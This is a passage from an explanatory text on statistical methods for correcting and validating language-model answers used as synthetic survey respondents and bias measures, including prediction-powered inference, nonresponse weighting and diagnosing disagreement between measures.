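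Human data is still needed even when models agree. Tigre and Souto also compared how warmly three older models and real Americans rated the Democratic Party from 0 to 100. The last column is the difference between Democrats and Republicans.

| Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 73.4 | 42.2 | 21.7 | 51.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 90.3 | 58.7 | 19.0 | 71.3 |
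| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 56.6 | 33.0 | 51.2 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.1 | 39.3 | 24.7 | 30.4 |

All three models put the groups in the right order, but their party gaps ranged from 30 to 71 points. GPT-4's ratings were 11 to 14 points too high in every group, but these similar errors cancelled out, so its party gap was almost exactly right. In the other two models, the error depended on the group. Errors of this kind, which Jessica Hullman warns about in the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, can distort a comparison between groups even when the model's average error is small.

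### Correcting a model with a small human sample

If some real people have answered the same questions, an analyst can estimate the model's average error and subtract it. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a method called prediction-powered inference:

corrected average = average of many model answers − average of (model answer − human answer)

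The second average covers only people with both a human and a model answer. Suppose 62% of 10,000 synthetic respondents support a policy. Among 500 real people, 52% support it, but the model predicted 60% for the same people. The model's estimate is 8 points too high, so subtracting 8 points from 62% gives a corrected figure of 54%.

The correction can be worse than ignoring the model. With plenty of synthetic answers, its variance is roughly Var(Y − F)/n, where Y is a human answer, F is the model's answer for the same person and n is the number of people. The human answers alone give Var(Y)/n. Since

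Var(Y − F) = Var(Y) + Var(F) − 2Cov(Y, F)

the model helps only if the correlation between Y and F is more than half the ratio of their standard deviations, SD(F)/SD(Y).

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues did not use this correction, but their figures on general attitudes show how it would work. Claude's answers had a correlation of 0.40 with people's, above the required 0.27, so using them would lower the variance by about 14%. GPT-4.1 mini's answers varied more, which made their spread more realistic but raised the required correlation to 0.43. Their actual correlation was 0.38, so using them would raise the variance by about 9%.

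Later versions of the method weight the model's answers, and the weight can fall to zero if the answers don't help. But Hullman reports that existing studies of human participants have gained at most about 15% in effective sample size. With that gain, 1,000 people would be as informative as 1,150, however many synthetic respondents the researcher adds.

According to Kutzner and colleagues, Krsteski and colleagues found biases of 24% to 86% in uncorrected population estimates. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that correcting the estimates with a small human sample reduced the bias to below 5%. When 1,000 human responses were available, using 60% to 80% of them for correction gave the best results.

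But correcting the overall average can make the estimate for a particular group worse. Tigre and Souto point out that, in the same research, a correction for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5%. Suppose a model's estimate is 4 points too low for women and 12 too high for men, in a population with equal numbers of each. The overall estimate is 4 points too high. Subtracting 4 points from both groups' estimates leaves women 8 points too low and men 8 too high. The average is now correct, but the error in the gap between men and women is still 16 points. An auditor who wants to correct the gap needs human answers from both groups and a separate correction for each.

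The people who answer a survey may also differ from those who don't. Tigre and Souto tested a correction for this:

estimate = average over everyone invited of [ m + (R/π)(Y − m) ]

Here m is a prediction of the person's answer, based on the language model's answer and the person's known characteristics. R is 1 if the person responded and 0 otherwise, and π is the estimated probability that they would respond. If someone had a 25% chance of responding, the error in their prediction counts four times, once for them and three times for similar people who didn't respond. The method requires a record of everyone invited, including those who didn't respond.

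Researchers tested this by hiding some of the human answers in two real datasets and trying to recover the full average. When the chance of an answer being hidden depended only on known characteristics, the 95% intervals contained the true average in 94.7% to 96.7% of runs. When it depended on the answer itself, the intervals contained the true average in at most 4.2% of runs, and estimates of how warmly people felt about a party were off by more than 5 points on a 100-point scale. The same problem could arise in a study of discrimination if employers who discriminate are less willing to take part. Adding more synthetic respondents or using a better formula would not fix it.

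### What to do when measures disagree

If two measures disagree by more than the noise floor, one of them may be wrong, they may measure different things, or the bias may change between the conditions in which the auditor used them.

| Explanation | Further test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One measure is wrong | Try both on cases with known answers, or repair a suspected fault | The faulty measure fails on the known cases, or the repair brings the two closer |
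| They measure different constructs | Apply both to the same outputs, with the same explicit definition | They agree once they use the same definition |
| The bias interacts with a condition | Use every measure in every condition | Each measure finds the same change between conditions |

The count of specific details in Boustanifar and Mansouri's study is an example of a faulty measure. Models had to divide the number of details by the total number of words, but some of their word counts were a tenth of the true number and others were more than double it. Substituting the true counts raised the average correlation between models from 0.23 to 0.47, so the wrong word counts explained part of the disagreement. Much of the rest came from models using different standards for what counted as a specific detail.

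The same study includes a clear case of models measuring different constructs. In a call about import tariffs, OpenAI's model gave the company a political-risk score of 0.75, while Alibaba's Qwen gave it zero. Both models mentioned the tariffs in their explanations, but they disagreed about whether tariffs are a political risk. A panel of bias judges could split in the same way over whether refusing to answer a question about one group is biased. Averaging their scores would hide that disagreement, which the auditor needs to settle.

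To identify a real interaction, the auditor has to separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the measure. For example, one audit might find a 6-point gender gap in interview recommendations without a persona, and another a 1-point gap in salary advice with one. Either the task or the persona could explain the difference. The auditor can find out which by putting both gaps on a common scale and measuring each with and without the persona. If the persona reduces both gaps by about 5 points, it interacts with gender. If the interview gap stays near 6 and the salary gap near 1, the difference comes from the tasks.

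Sometimes the available data can't show whether an interaction is real. Models' scores in Kumar's study followed a different pattern after translation, perhaps because the models' stereotypes differ between languages, which would be a real interaction, or perhaps because translation changed what some items measured. Restricting the analysis to translations that another model rated fully faithful hardly changed the overall drop, so obvious translation errors are an unlikely explanation. But those ratings came from a model rather than a native speaker, and a faithful translation of an American stereotype may not be a stereotype in Korea. Separating the two explanations would require items written and checked by people who know the stereotypes of each culture.
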